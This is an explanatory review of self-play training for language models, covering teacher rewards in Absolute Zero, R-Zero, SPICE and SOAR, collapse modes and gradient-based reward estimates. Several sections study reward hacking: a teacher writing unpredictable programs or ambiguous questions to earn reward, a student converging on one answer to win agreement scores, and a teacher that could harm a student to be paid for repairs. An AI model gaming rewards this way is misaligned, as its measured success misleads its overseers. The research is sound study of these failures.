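Many generated problems are too hard or too easy for the student to learn from. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher insert bugs into software projects for a student to repair. The student tried to repair each of 63 bugs four times. It failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, so it could learn from only the other 13 through GRPO.

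The derivation concerns the student's success on the problem itself, and the formula doesn't depend on the target set. A problem at p = 0.5 can change the student a lot, but the change may not improve its performance on the target set. Sundaram and colleagues tested a difficulty reward in SOAR for this reason.

### Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE

In *Absolute Zero*, where reinforcement learning trains one model in both roles, the teacher's reward is the student's failure rate, 1 − p, except that problems the student always or never solves earn nothing. The reward is therefore highest for problems the student solves only once in all its attempts, not for those it solves half the time. *Absolute Zero* calls this a learnability reward and describes it as the improvement expected from training on the problem, but the formula uses only the failure rate.

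Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, do without an interpreter or any other source of correct answers. Their teacher and student start as copies of one model and then have separate weights, and reinforcement learning trains them in turn. The student answers each new mathematics question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the teacher's reward is

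1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

less a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the batch. The trained teacher then writes 8,000 questions, and the student trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. The student's reward is 1 for matching the majority answer.

R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9%. A student that trained on questions from an untrained teacher reached 45.0%, so training the teacher contributed 4.9 points. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the contribution was only 1.6 points.

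Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, take questions and answers from documents. A single model plays both roles, and reinforcement learning trains it in each. As the teacher, it reads a document and writes a question with an answer from the text. As the student, it has to answer without the document. The teacher's reward is

exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02),

where V is the variance of the student's results over eight attempts. A badly formatted question earns −0.1.

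The three formulas give these rewards for eight attempts, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty and counting agreement with the majority as success in its column:

| Successes out of 8 | *Absolute Zero* | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
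| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

SPICE's questions became harder as training went on. Given a passage about the solar system, the teacher first generated a question about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later it generated one about an alien moon that causes perfect eclipses, where finding the distance to the star requires reasoning about angular size. When Liu and colleagues froze the student at step 200 and gave it questions from later teachers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they froze the teacher instead, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later students.

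With a small teacher that adapted, the 4-billion-parameter model's average score across mathematics and general reasoning rose from 35.8% to 44.9%. A much larger frozen teacher, with 32 billion parameters, raised it slightly less, to 43.0%.

Liu and colleagues also tried four rewards within SPICE. The *Absolute Zero* formula gave 40.7%, a reward of 1 for any problem the student sometimes solves gave 41.4%, the R-Zero formula gave 43.6% and their own gave 44.9%. This suggests that aiming for a 50% solve rate helps. But when Chae, Alam and Rastogi (*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, 2025) replaced the original reward in *Absolute Zero* with one that peaks at a 50% solve rate, validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains must come largely from other parts of the system. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the best formula may depend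 on the setting.

### Flawed problems can earn the full reward

The question "A right-angled triangle has sides of 3 and 4. How long is the third side?" has two answers, 5 if 3 and 4 are the two shorter sides and √7 if 4 is the longest side. A student that gives each answer half the time earns the teacher the maximum reward in R-Zero and SPICE. Training then pushes the student towards one of two equally good readings.

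A wrong reference answer can do more damage. By convention, −3² is −9, but a common mistake is to answer 9. If the student gives each answer half the time, the solve rate is 50% whether the reference is −9 or 9, and the teacher gets the full reward either way. But a reference of 9 trains the student to make the mistake. In general, if p is the solve rate, p(1 − p) doesn't change when p becomes 1 − p, so when a question has two likely answers, the teacher gets the same reward whichever one it marks as correct.

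R-Zero has a version of this problem because it uses the student's majority answer as the reference. If the student gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, training reinforces the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues report that the share of correct references in R-Zero fell from 79% to 63% as training continued.

Huang and colleagues point out that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous, so their filter removes some bad questions as well as hard ones. Without the filter, the average fell from 49.1% to 47.4% in mathematics and from 31.2% to 26.7% in general reasoning. But the triangle question, with five votes for each answer, passes it.

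*Learning What to Practice*, a system from September 2026, checks for this case by comparing the votes for the two most common answers. A five-to-five split suggests that the question can be read in two ways, whereas five matching answers and five different wrong ones suggest an ordinary hard question. The check does not help when most of the student's answers make the same mistake.

Another proposal, *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), keeps R-Zero's reward and also rewards the teacher when several students disagree with one another. The added reward steers the teacher towards harder questions, but an ambiguous question can also make several students disagree, just as it can make one student give inconsistent answers.

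Even a well-posed problem of the right difficulty may not teach the intended skill. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises this objection for models that learn to use tools on images. A student may be uncertain about a question that it could answer without a tool, and practising that question would not improve its tool use.

It is unclear how to define a solve rate for open-ended tasks, such as interpreting a metaphor. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) notes that without a measure of success, a teacher may alternate between proposing trivial tasks and ones that are far too hard.

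### How self-play breaks down

These systems often improve for a while and then stop or get worse. In R-Zero, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached its best mathematics score after one iteration, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved for three before it declined. Larger models declined later, but performance eventually fell at every size Huang and colleagues tested.

Chae and colleagues examined *Absolute Zero* with programming models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The entropy of the models' token choices fell during training, meaning their outputs became less varied. Entropy fell more slowly when the teaching role received no updates. The trained models did better than the original ones with only a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results suggest that self-play mostly made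 the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find.

A teacher can also keep its reward high by writing the same few kinds of question. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that most of this narrowing in R-Zero happened between the first and second iterations. Measures of repeated wording did not detect it because the teacher varied the phrasing while reusing the same templates.

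*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that flawed problems can cause a collapse. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one model both to write Python programs and to predict their output. They varied how they scored the predictions and whether a program had to pass a check before the student could train on it. To pass, a program had to run without errors and produce the same output twice.

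They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every program has exactly one possible output.

| How the student's predictions were scored | Check on programs | Accuracy in Python (14% before training) | Accuracy in the artificial language (53% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the actual output | Yes | 71% | 61% |
| By agreement with its other predictions | Yes | 67% | 60–63% |
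| Against the actual output | No | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| By agreement with its other predictions | No | Below 1% | 18–38% |

Without the check, more and more of the Python problems were programs whose output can change from run to run, for example because it depends on how Python orders the items in a set. Nobody can predict such an output reliably, so the student fails and the teacher is rewarded. The artificial language rules these programs out, and in that language the student kept roughly its original accuracy as long as it was scored against actual outputs.

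Scoring by agreement failed in both languages when there was no check. The student could get the full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong, and it soon did. With this kind of scoring, a teacher whose reward used the actual outputs sped up this collapse. Pu and colleagues think this teacher's cleaner programs made it easier for the student's answers to converge.

They conclude that checking the problems matters more than the choice of reward. Their experiments support this for the rewards they tried, but all of those rewards were highest for problems the student never solved. They did not test a reward that peaks when the student solves a problem 50% of the time. Such a reward would remove the incentive to write impossible problems, but a program that prints one of two results at random could still earn the maximum. That program would also pass the check half the time, because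 that is how often two runs would agree.

When the check let through 5% of the failing programs, the gap between the student's agreement score and its real accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Validation accuracy stayed stable until the check let through a much larger share, so a team that watched only validation accuracy would not have noticed the problem early.

### Keeping the problems varied, correct and within reach

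Dineen and colleagues tried to stop the teacher from settling into templates by blocking a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary in each batch, exempting the tokens needed for the output format. The teacher could not rely on any fixed phrase because some of its words might be blocked in the next batch. Sampling more randomly did not work because the teacher then produced too few valid questions.

With 8-billion-parameter models, blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the student's average from 39.4% to 43.8%. The untrained model scored 38.9%, so five iterations of self-play without blocking added only half a point. Most of the 4.4-point gain came from three small competition sets whose scores vary a lot between runs, and accuracy on the much larger MATH-500 fell slightly. With 4-billion-parameter models, blocking 15% raised the average by one point and blocking 25% lowered it by almost two.

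Wrong reference answers need a different remedy. In *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (Yeo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes each mathematics problem as equations in SymPy, a symbolic algebra program. SymPy calculates the answer, and the language model then turns the equations into a word problem. Only the student is trained by reinforcement learning. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the system rewrites the model's instructions based on the student's mistakes.

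Yeo and colleagues also check that problems are not hard merely because they are very long or badly written. Starting from 100 existing problems, their method improved the student by 8%, compared with 4% from training on those problems alone. SymPy ensures that the answer to the equations is correct, but the word problem can still misstate them.

Liang and colleagues address problems that are too hard for the student. A difficulty reward is zero for a bug the student never repairs. There were 47 such bugs, and a frozen, stronger model repaired 17 of them at least once. The student can learn from those repairs by supervised fine-tuning. After 12 steps of this training, Liang and colleagues retested the student on five bugs it had always failed to repair, and it now repaired three of them some of the time. Reinforcement learning could then continue the training.

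In the full system, the teacher inserts bugs and earns a reward when the student can use a bug in either way. Three rounds of training raised the student's score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play without the stronger model reached 29.1%, and adding the stronger model's repairs without the new selection rules reached 29.9%. The standard deviations are a little over one point, so the full system's 1.8-point advantage over that last variant is modest.

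How hard the problems should be therefore depends on how the student trains. The student can't learn from a problem with a 0% solve rate through GRPO, but it can through supervised fine-tuning if someone supplies a solution.

### Help that disappears with the conversation

A teacher can also earn a reward by helping the student with its current problem. In *WST*, Ge, Li and Huang (2025) trained small models to write instructions for larger ones. For each mathematics problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher wrote advice, and a 7-billion-parameter student attempted the problem ten times with the advice in its prompt. The teacher's reward was the student's average score with the advice minus its average score without it. They trained the teacher with GRPO and left the student's weights unchanged.

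Ge and colleagues report relative improvements of 98% on MATH-500 and 45% on GSM8K. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher to make a student's replies more helpful and less harmful, which improved the combined score by 134%. Before they were trained as teachers, the same small models gave advice that did not help the 7-billion-parameter Qwen students. Advice from GPT-4o-mini made results slightly worse on two of the three tests.

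The reward doesn't distinguish a good teaching strategy from a good answer. The teacher could solve the problem itself and give the student the answer, which would raise the student's score without teaching it anything. Sherpa (Xu et al.) prevents this with its checker for revealed answers.

Sherpa's tutor also has to find out how each student prefers to learn. For example, one simulated student accepts only messages that break the problem into smaller goals, and another wants an explanation of why a step is valid. If a message doesn't fit the student's preference, the student never receives it, and the tutor gets a short complaint instead. A tutor trained only with a student that had no preference reached an average accuracy of 52.0% across all seven student types, compared with 69.0% for one trained with four types. The more varied training even raised accuracy with the student that had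 no preference, from 63.1% to 76.2%. Part of the overall gain comes from learning to get messages accepted, which matters less for a student that reads everything.

Xu and colleagues point out that the student's unaided score doesn't depend on the tutor, because the student is frozen. Subtracting that score makes this reward look like a measure of learning, but maximising the difference is the same as maximising the student's success while it can see the conversation.

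If S is the student's score and m is the teacher's message, the reward for help within a conversation is

S(θ, problem with m) − S(θ, problem),

whereas the reward for a training edit is

S(θ′, D) − S(θ, D), where θ′ = Update(θ, m).

Only the second formula measures how well the student performs without the message. A message such as "substitute u = x²" might raise the student's success rate on one integral from 10% to 90%, but that doesn't show whether the student would try a substitution on the next one.

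Text that works well in a prompt can be almost useless as training material. In SEAL's knowledge experiment, fine-tuning on a passage alone barely helped, but fine-tuning on rewrites of it did help. Rewarding a teacher for help within a conversation would have given it no incentive to produce the rewrites instead of the original passage.

This kind of help is still useful when nobody can change the student's weights, as with a commercial model available only through an interface. However, the teacher then has to run every time the student does. Unlike Cetin and colleagues, neither Ge and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues fine-tuned students on what their teachers wrote, so it is unknown whether those messages would make good training data.

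## Rewarding a teacher for measured improvement

In SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues train the student on the teacher's edits and use the change in the student's score on the target set as the teacher's reward. They train both models with reinforcement learning, starting from copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

### One step of the outer loop

SOAR repeats these steps up to 200 times:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, which form four sets of 64.
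2. The system draws 64 hard problems from the target set.
3. Four copies of the student train on each set for ten updates, which makes 16 copies in all.
4. Each trained copy answers the 64 hard problems once, choosing the most probable token at every position.
5. The reward for a set is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the student's accuracy before training.
6. RLOO updates the teacher, with the same reward for all 64 problems in a set. The system then discards the trained copies.

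The teacher gets the same prompt every time. The prompt lists some branches of mathematics and specifies a format, but contains no example problems because the teacher often copied them in early trials.

The system rejects any output without a readable question and answer, and keeps sampling until it has 256 problems. An accepted output x then has probability π_φ(x)/Z, where Z is the chance that an output passes the filter, so the gradient of its log-probability is ∇ log π_φ(x) − ∇ log Z. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the second term cancels in RLOO, because it is the same for every accepted output and the RLOO scores in a group add up to zero.

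In the inner loop, each update uses eight problems, and the student attempts each one 32 times. Over ten updates, each copy writes 2,560 answers, and the 16 copies write about 41,000 in total. The student earns a small part of its reward for putting any answer in the required format and the rest for matching the teacher's answer, which is not checked for correctness.

### Measuring a gain of one problem

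One extra right answer out of 64 is a gain of 1/64, or about 0.0156. The student fails almost all of the hard problems, so the gains SOAR has to detect are about this size. In one run on HARP, a collection of competition problems, the student's accuracy on the target set stayed in the low single digits throughout.

At this scale, luck matters a lot. Copies that train on the same set still sample different attempts, so they end up with slightly different weights, which can decide whether a copy solves a borderline problem. Suppose copies trained on set A solve one hard problem on average, copies trained on set B solve two, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. With one copy per set, set A gets the higher reward about 18% of the time despite being worse, and the two sets tie 21% of the time. With four copies per set, these figures fall to 9% and 6%.

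Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation of the reward but takes four times the compute. Halving it again would take 16 runs per set. Testing all the copies on the same 64 problems removes another source of noise, because no set gets an easier test.

Subtracting the student's earlier accuracy does not change the teacher's update, because RLOO compares the four sets with one another and their shared starting score cancels. The system needs the subtraction to decide when to move the student forward.

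SOAR replaces its starting student through *promotion*. When the average reward over the last three outer steps exceeds 0.01, the system selects the set with the highest reward. Of the four student copies trained on that set, the one with the median reward becomes the new starting student. Choosing the median reduces the risk of promoting a copy that scored well by luck.

The threshold of 0.01 can be smaller than one problem out of 64 because it applies to an average. Over three outer steps, 48 trained copies give 3,072 answers, so an average gain of 0.01 means about 31 more right answers than the starting student would have given.

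In the HARP run, the teacher's reward fluctuated at first, then rose from step 18 to step 27 and triggered a promotion. The reward fell afterwards because problems that had helped the old student were less useful to the new one. It rose again from step 80 to step 86, leading to another promotion. No run had more than four promotions.

### Why losses have to count

Suppose that the student keeps its weights after every set, and let S₀, S₁, …, S_T be its successive scores. If the reward is the signed change in score, the teacher's total is

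(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S_T − S_{T−1}) = S_T − S₀.

A teacher that takes the student from 50 to 40 and back to 50 earns −10 + 10 = 0.

Now suppose the teacher earns points for gains and zero for losses. If the student's score goes from 50 to 40, 50, 40 and 50 again, the teacher earns 0 + 10 + 0 + 10 = 20 points, although the student is no better than at the start. In general, the teacher's total is the student's net gain, S_T − S₀, plus all the points the student lost along the way.

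Whether a teacher would learn to harm the student and then be rewarded for the repair depends on how the outer loop assigns credit. If an edit gets credit only for its immediate effect, a harmful edit gets no reward, and only the repair becomes more likely. If an edit also gets credit for later rewards, as in most multi-step reinforcement learning, the teacher benefits from harming the student first.

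Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They describe a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving towards a goal but lost nothing for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. Their solution, potential-based reward shaping, limits the extra rewards to the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form to a task does not change which policies are optimal.

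If Φ is the student's score and γ is 1, F is the signed gain in that score. In reward shaping, F is added to another reward, whereas here it is the whole reward. But the teacher's total gain is S_T − S₀, the student's final score minus its starting score. Since the starting score is fixed, a teacher that maximises its total gain also maximises the student's final score.

With a discount, the simple difference in scores no longer prevents the teacher from gaining reward for a temporary rise. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a student's score that rises from 50 to 60 and then falls back gives the teacher 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 point. Under Ng and colleagues' formula, the total is the same as if the student had stayed at 50.

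SOAR prevents this exploit by resetting the student. If a training set lowers the score of a copy of the student from 50 to 40, SOAR discards that copy and starts the next step from the student that scored 50. The teacher never gets a damaged student to repair, so the exploit would fail even if losses earned zero reward. Changes carry forward only when a student is promoted, which requires a positive average gain, although a lucky test can still promote a student that has not improved.

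Counting losses as zero would still weaken the reward, because a harmful set would receive no less than a useless one. It would also reward noise. If a useless set's measured gain varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, its average reward would be about 0.008, which is close to SOAR's promotion threshold. A useless set with noisier results would receive more.

Promotion makes further gains harder, so a teacher that maximised its total reward over all 200 steps might do best by keeping its average reward just below 0.01 to avoid it. SOAR updates the teacher on each step's rewards separately, so nothing in its training favours this strategy.

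### Results on the hard problems

The hard problems, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts of up to 1,024 tokens each, come from three mathematics benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original problems | Hard problems for training | Hard problems for the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 359 | 360 |
| HARP | 4,768 | 714 | 714 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 158 | 158 |

All the MATH problems came from the benchmark's official test set. The model solved 60% of the official training problems but only 37% of the test problems, so it had probably seen some of the training problems before.

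Sundaram and colleagues rewarded the teachers on either MATH or HARP and used OlympiadBench only to test transfer. They tested the promoted student directly. They also collected the problem sets that led to promotions and trained new students on these "promotion questions" together with the hard training problems. This second test shows whether the problems are useful beyond one student's training run.

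The table gives pass@32 on the final test, with standard deviations where they are at least 0.1 points. For SOAR on OlympiadBench, the first figure comes from teachers rewarded on MATH and the second from teachers rewarded on HARP.

| Student | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.5 ± 1.3% | 6.4% | 5.8 ± 1.0% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6% | 8.2 ± 1.0% | 6.9 ± 2.7% |
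| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts | 12.4 ± 7.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Promoted student | 18.1 ± 2.4% | 11.8 ± 1.2% | 9.9 ± 2.2%; 11.7 ± 1.6% |
| New student, promotion questions | 18.9 ± 5.3% | 12.3 ± 2.0% | 10.6 ± 2.7%; 12.0 ± 3.0% |
| New student, 128 questions from the trained teacher | 19.1 ± 3.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% | 9.0 ± 4.0%; 11.1 ± 2.9% |
| New student, 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9% | 11.9 ± 0.9% | 14.6 ± 1.4% |
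| New student, 6,750 real MATH problems | 22.0 ± 2.4% | 16.2 ± 0.4% | 13.1 ± 0.7% |

On MATH, training with the promotion questions raised pass@32 by 9.3 points over training on the hard problems alone, from about 35 of the 360 test problems solved to about 68. Giving the student four times as many attempts at each hard problem during training added only 2.8 points. On HARP, the promotion questions raised pass@32 by 4.1 points.

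On OlympiadBench, questions from teachers rewarded on MATH added 3.7 points and questions from teachers rewarded on HARP added 5.1. (The main text of the paper gives 6 and 3 points, which does not match its detailed results.)

Pass@1 on MATH rose from 0.5% to 1.7%, so the student still fails a typical problem on nearly every attempt.

Training on the promotion questions gave 75% as much improvement as training on the 6,750 real problems on MATH, and about 50% as much on HARP. But on MATH, 128 randomly chosen real problems worked almost as well as all 6,750 and better than SOAR's questions, so anyone with a hundred or so suitable exercises may not need the outer loop. On HARP, SOAR's questions did about as well as 128 real MATH problems and better than 128 real HARP problems, which gave 8.7%.

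The results for promotion questions may slightly overstate the typical gain. Sundaram and colleagues trained four teachers on each benchmark but evaluated two sets of promotion questions, taken from runs with several promotions. The results for questions sampled from the trained teachers are more representative because they cover all four teachers. With these questions, the gain is 9.5 points on MATH and 3.0 on HARP.

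### Comparison with a difficulty reward

To test whether measuring improvement is worth the trouble, Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero* instead. This reward is the student's failure rate on a question, or zero if the student never succeeds. The student attempted each question 32 times, and every question in a set received the set's average reward, as in SOAR.

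| Reward used to train the teacher | MATH pass@32 | HARP pass@32 | Effective number of different questions among 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | Not reported | 34.9 |
| Difficulty | 14.1 ± 7.5% | 9.6 ± 2.1% | 10.8 |
| Measured improvement | 19.1 ± 3.7% | 11.2 ± 1.7% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |

The last column is the Vendi score, which measures diversity. It would be 128 if the questions were entirely unlike one another and 1 if they were all the same. The difficulty reward rose smoothly during training, while the diversity of the questions fell. Students of one of the three difficulty-trained teachers made little or no progress on any benchmark, although some of the others were very effective.

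The form of the two rewards could explain the difference in diversity. A difficulty reward scores each question on its own, so a teacher can repeat one successful kind of question 64 times without losing reward. Measured improvement scores the set as a whole, and a student will probably improve less from 64 near-copies than from 64 varied questions. The noisy measured reward may also have changed the teacher less, leaving more of its original diversity intact.

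This experiment doesn't settle whether measured improvement beats every difficulty reward. Sundaram and colleagues say their difficulty reward favours questions the student solves about half the time, but their formula gives 0.97 to a question solved once in 32 attempts and only 0.5 to one solved half the time. A reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate might have worked better, as it did in SPICE. Difficulty rewards can also score each question separately without extra computation, but averaging over the set removed that advantage.

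The evidence of instability comes from few teachers. Eight were trained on measured improvement, four for each benchmark, and three were trained on difficulty. If both kinds were equally likely to fail, a single failure among the eleven would be in the difficulty group 27% of the time. The loss of diversity is stronger evidence, because it is large and appeared during training as the reward rose.

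### Useful problems with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the generated problems:

| | Untrained teacher | Difficulty reward | Measured improvement | Promotion questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well posed | 53.6% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| Correct answer | 23.2% | 55.5% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| Ambiguous | 42.4% | 33.6% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| Arithmetic error in the answer | 23.7% | 5.7% | 29.0% | 25.0% |

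Only 32.8% of the promotion questions had fully correct answers. An early question in the HARP run asked for the cost of a tarp to cover a 15-by-8-metre garden at 10.50 per square metre, and its answer, 1,260, was correct. By the second promotion, the questions were shorter and contained more equations. One asked for the value of x in x³ − y³ = (2x + 3y)y² and gave 3 as the answer, although any value of x satisfies the equation when y is half of x.

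Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied, coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a student that has stopped improving. The difficulty-trained teachers fit this conclusion because they gave more correct answers but produced worse students. However, their questions were also much less varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of correctness.

A wrong answer may do little harm. If none of the student's 32 attempts matches it, those attempts earn nearly equal rewards, and the student learns almost nothing from the problem. Most of the student's improvement could then come from the third of the questions that have correct answers. One could test this directly by correcting the answers in a set of promotion questions and comparing students trained on the original and corrected versions.

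The small reward for using the right format cannot explain the gain over training on hard problems alone, because students in both conditions received it.

*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) is evidence that correctness matters in other settings. In its experiments on integrals, a verifier checks the generated problems before a student trains on them with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the student's single-attempt accuracy on three tests was 11.7 to 20.3 points higher than in R-Zero's best round. R-Zero, which uses the student's majority answer as the reference, did worse than ordinary GRPO.

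The two findings are compatible. R-Zero's student keeps training on the teacher's questions whether or not they help, so damage can accumulate. SOAR discards most of its trained students and keeps one only after a measured gain. The students it keeps also trained on only 128 to 256 generated questions, which limits the harm that wrong answers can do.

### How much the teacher's training adds

The untrained teacher could already write useful problems. When Sundaram and colleagues trained new students on its problems, some did as well as students of the trained teachers, but others did much worse. On MATH and HARP, the average student of a trained teacher did about as well as the best students of the untrained one. On OlympiadBench, the two groups' scores overlapped more.

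The outer loop therefore mainly makes good results more reliable, at least on problems like those in the target set. It does more than pick the best question sets the teacher happened to write, because new questions from the trained teachers worked about as well on MATH as the saved promotion questions. Teachers trained without promotion did worse, which suggests that adapting to an improving student also helped.

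The trained teachers had not become better at solving the hard problems themselves, so Sundaram and colleagues conclude that writing useful exercises and solving hard problems are largely separate abilities.

SOAR's result depends on the teacher writing each question and its answer in a single output. When Sundaram and colleagues had it write the question first and the answer in a second turn, the reward soon stopped rising and no run had more than one promotion. Pass@32 on MATH was between 8.0% and 11.4%, little better than after training on the hard problems alone.

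All the published figures are for one 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In the slides *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram says that new results with an 8-billion-parameter model show the same trends, but gives no numbers.

### What it costs to measure every gain

A full SOAR run has 200 outer steps with 16 inner loops each, or 3,200 inner loops. It took 48 to 60 hours on 32 H100 or H200 GPUs, which is 1,536 to 1,920 GPU-hours. Training one new student for evaluation took about 96 GPU-hours.

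A SOAR run uses 16 to 20 times as much compute as training a single student. This weakens the comparison with direct training on the hard problems, because that baseline received only four times as many attempts per problem. More compute might not have helped the baseline match SOAR, though, since longer training on the hard problems alone eventually made test results worse.

A more demanding baseline would use the same compute as one SOAR run without training the teacher. Researchers could train 16 to 20 students on different sets of the untrained teacher's questions and keep the best student. However, they would need a reliable way to identify it, and Sundaram and colleagues found that small validation sets were extremely noisy.

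The first independent reimplementation, in *CompassPlay*, is too limited to count as a replication. No public code was available, so it follows the original paper's description, with five departures, including a different inner-loop algorithm. It ran once, for 20 outer steps, and used 109 GPU-hours. In the original HARP run, the first promotion came at about step 27, so 20 steps may be too few for the method to work.

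In INFUSER, Chen and colleagues avoid this cost by estimating the improvement from gradients.

### Other ways to use hard problems and measured scores

SOAR's teacher never sees the hard problems, so it can learn about them only through its reward. *GASP* (2026) instead builds exercises from hard programming problems that a standard reinforcement learning run failed to solve. The teacher writes an easier version of a hard problem and then a harder version of that exercise, gradually approaching the original. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GASP raised pass@20 by 2.5% over unguided self-play. It also solved some of the hard problems that no baseline had solved. Seeing the hard problems gives the teacher far more information than a score does, but the exercises may stay close to those problems, which SOAR's design avoids.

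A language model can also use the student's scores without reinforcement learning. In *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes instructions telling a fixed teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, to adopt particular habits, such as testing a repair under several settings. The agent selects 512 of the teacher's demonstrations, and a student trains on them by supervised fine-tuning. The agent then studies the student's scores and transcripts before the next round. As in SOAR's inner loop, the student starts from the same checkpoint each round.

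After at most five rounds, the 9-billion-parameter student had these scores:

| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | BrowseComp (web research) | Doc2Repo (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5% | 35.5% | 33.4% |
| Random successful demonstrations | 26.6% | 46.9% | 36.1% |
| AutoMaster | 35.6% | 51.5% | 40.8% |

With AutoMaster, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 1.4 to 5.6 points higher than it did after training on random successful demonstrations. AutoMaster also beat ordinary demonstrations of the same tasks in all six comparisons, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain its advantage. The standard deviations come from repeated tests of each trained student, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

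AutoMaster needs to train only a handful of students, while SOAR runs thousands of inner loops. This is partly because AutoMaster's agent can read what the student did wrong, whereas SOAR's teacher gets only one number for 64 problems. But AutoMaster relies on two models much stronger than the student, while SOAR starts with two copies of the same small model.

Measured gains can also be biased toward the short term, since SOAR tests its students after only ten updates, or slightly more once a student has been promoted. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this for a reinforcement learning agent in Craftax, a survival game, with 256 goals described in text. A language model estimates whether practising a goal will help with others later, and whether practising a goal directly is likely to work when its success rate is low. With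 these estimates, the agent made substantial progress on some goals where a method based only on recent progress achieved little or nothing.

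## Estimating improvement from gradients

In each outer step, SOAR trains 16 copies of the student to get four rewards, one for each set of 64 problems. Gradients can provide a separate reward for every problem with less compute. The gradient of the student's score on the target set is the direction in which a small change to the student's weights would raise that score fastest. If training on a problem moves the weights in roughly this direction, the problem probably helps. Checking this doesn't require training a separate student.

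### Differentiating through training

The most direct way to use gradients is to follow them back through the student's whole training run. In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang, Zhu and colleagues optimise the training examples themselves. They train a network on a few synthetic images, measure its loss on real ones, and calculate how changing each pixel would have altered that loss. They then adjust the pixels and repeat. On MNIST, ten synthetic images, one for each digit, were enough to train a network with known starting weights to about 94% accuracy.

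MAML, or model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine presented in 2017, optimises a model's starting weights instead. It looks for a starting point from which a few training steps on a new task produce a good model. Suppose the model takes one step, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and α the learning rate. If M is the loss on held-out examples, the gradient of M(θ′) with respect to the starting weights is

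(I − αH) ∇M(θ′),

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of L. Every further training step adds another factor of this kind.

*Meta Pseudo Labels* (2021), by Pham, Dai and colleagues, trains a teacher to label unlabelled images for a student. The student takes a step of supervised training on these labels, and the teacher then learns from the student's performance on images with known correct labels. Because the teacher samples its labels, its update is a policy gradient. The reward is roughly the inner product of the student's gradient on the correct labels and its gradient on the teacher's labels. It is positive when the step on the teacher's labels also improves the student's performance on the correctly labelled images.

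Working backwards through many training steps, or *unrolling* the run, takes a lot of memory and time for a large model. The calculation needs the student's state at every step. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the Adam optimiser, that state is the weights and two running averages for each weight, or about 96 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. Ten steps would take almost a terabyte. Saving fewer states and recomputing the rest reduces the memory needed but takes extra time, as does calculating the second derivatives. The method is also harder to apply to text than to images, because an algorithm can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot make a word slightly different. A teacher that writes exercises therefore needs a reward for each finished text.

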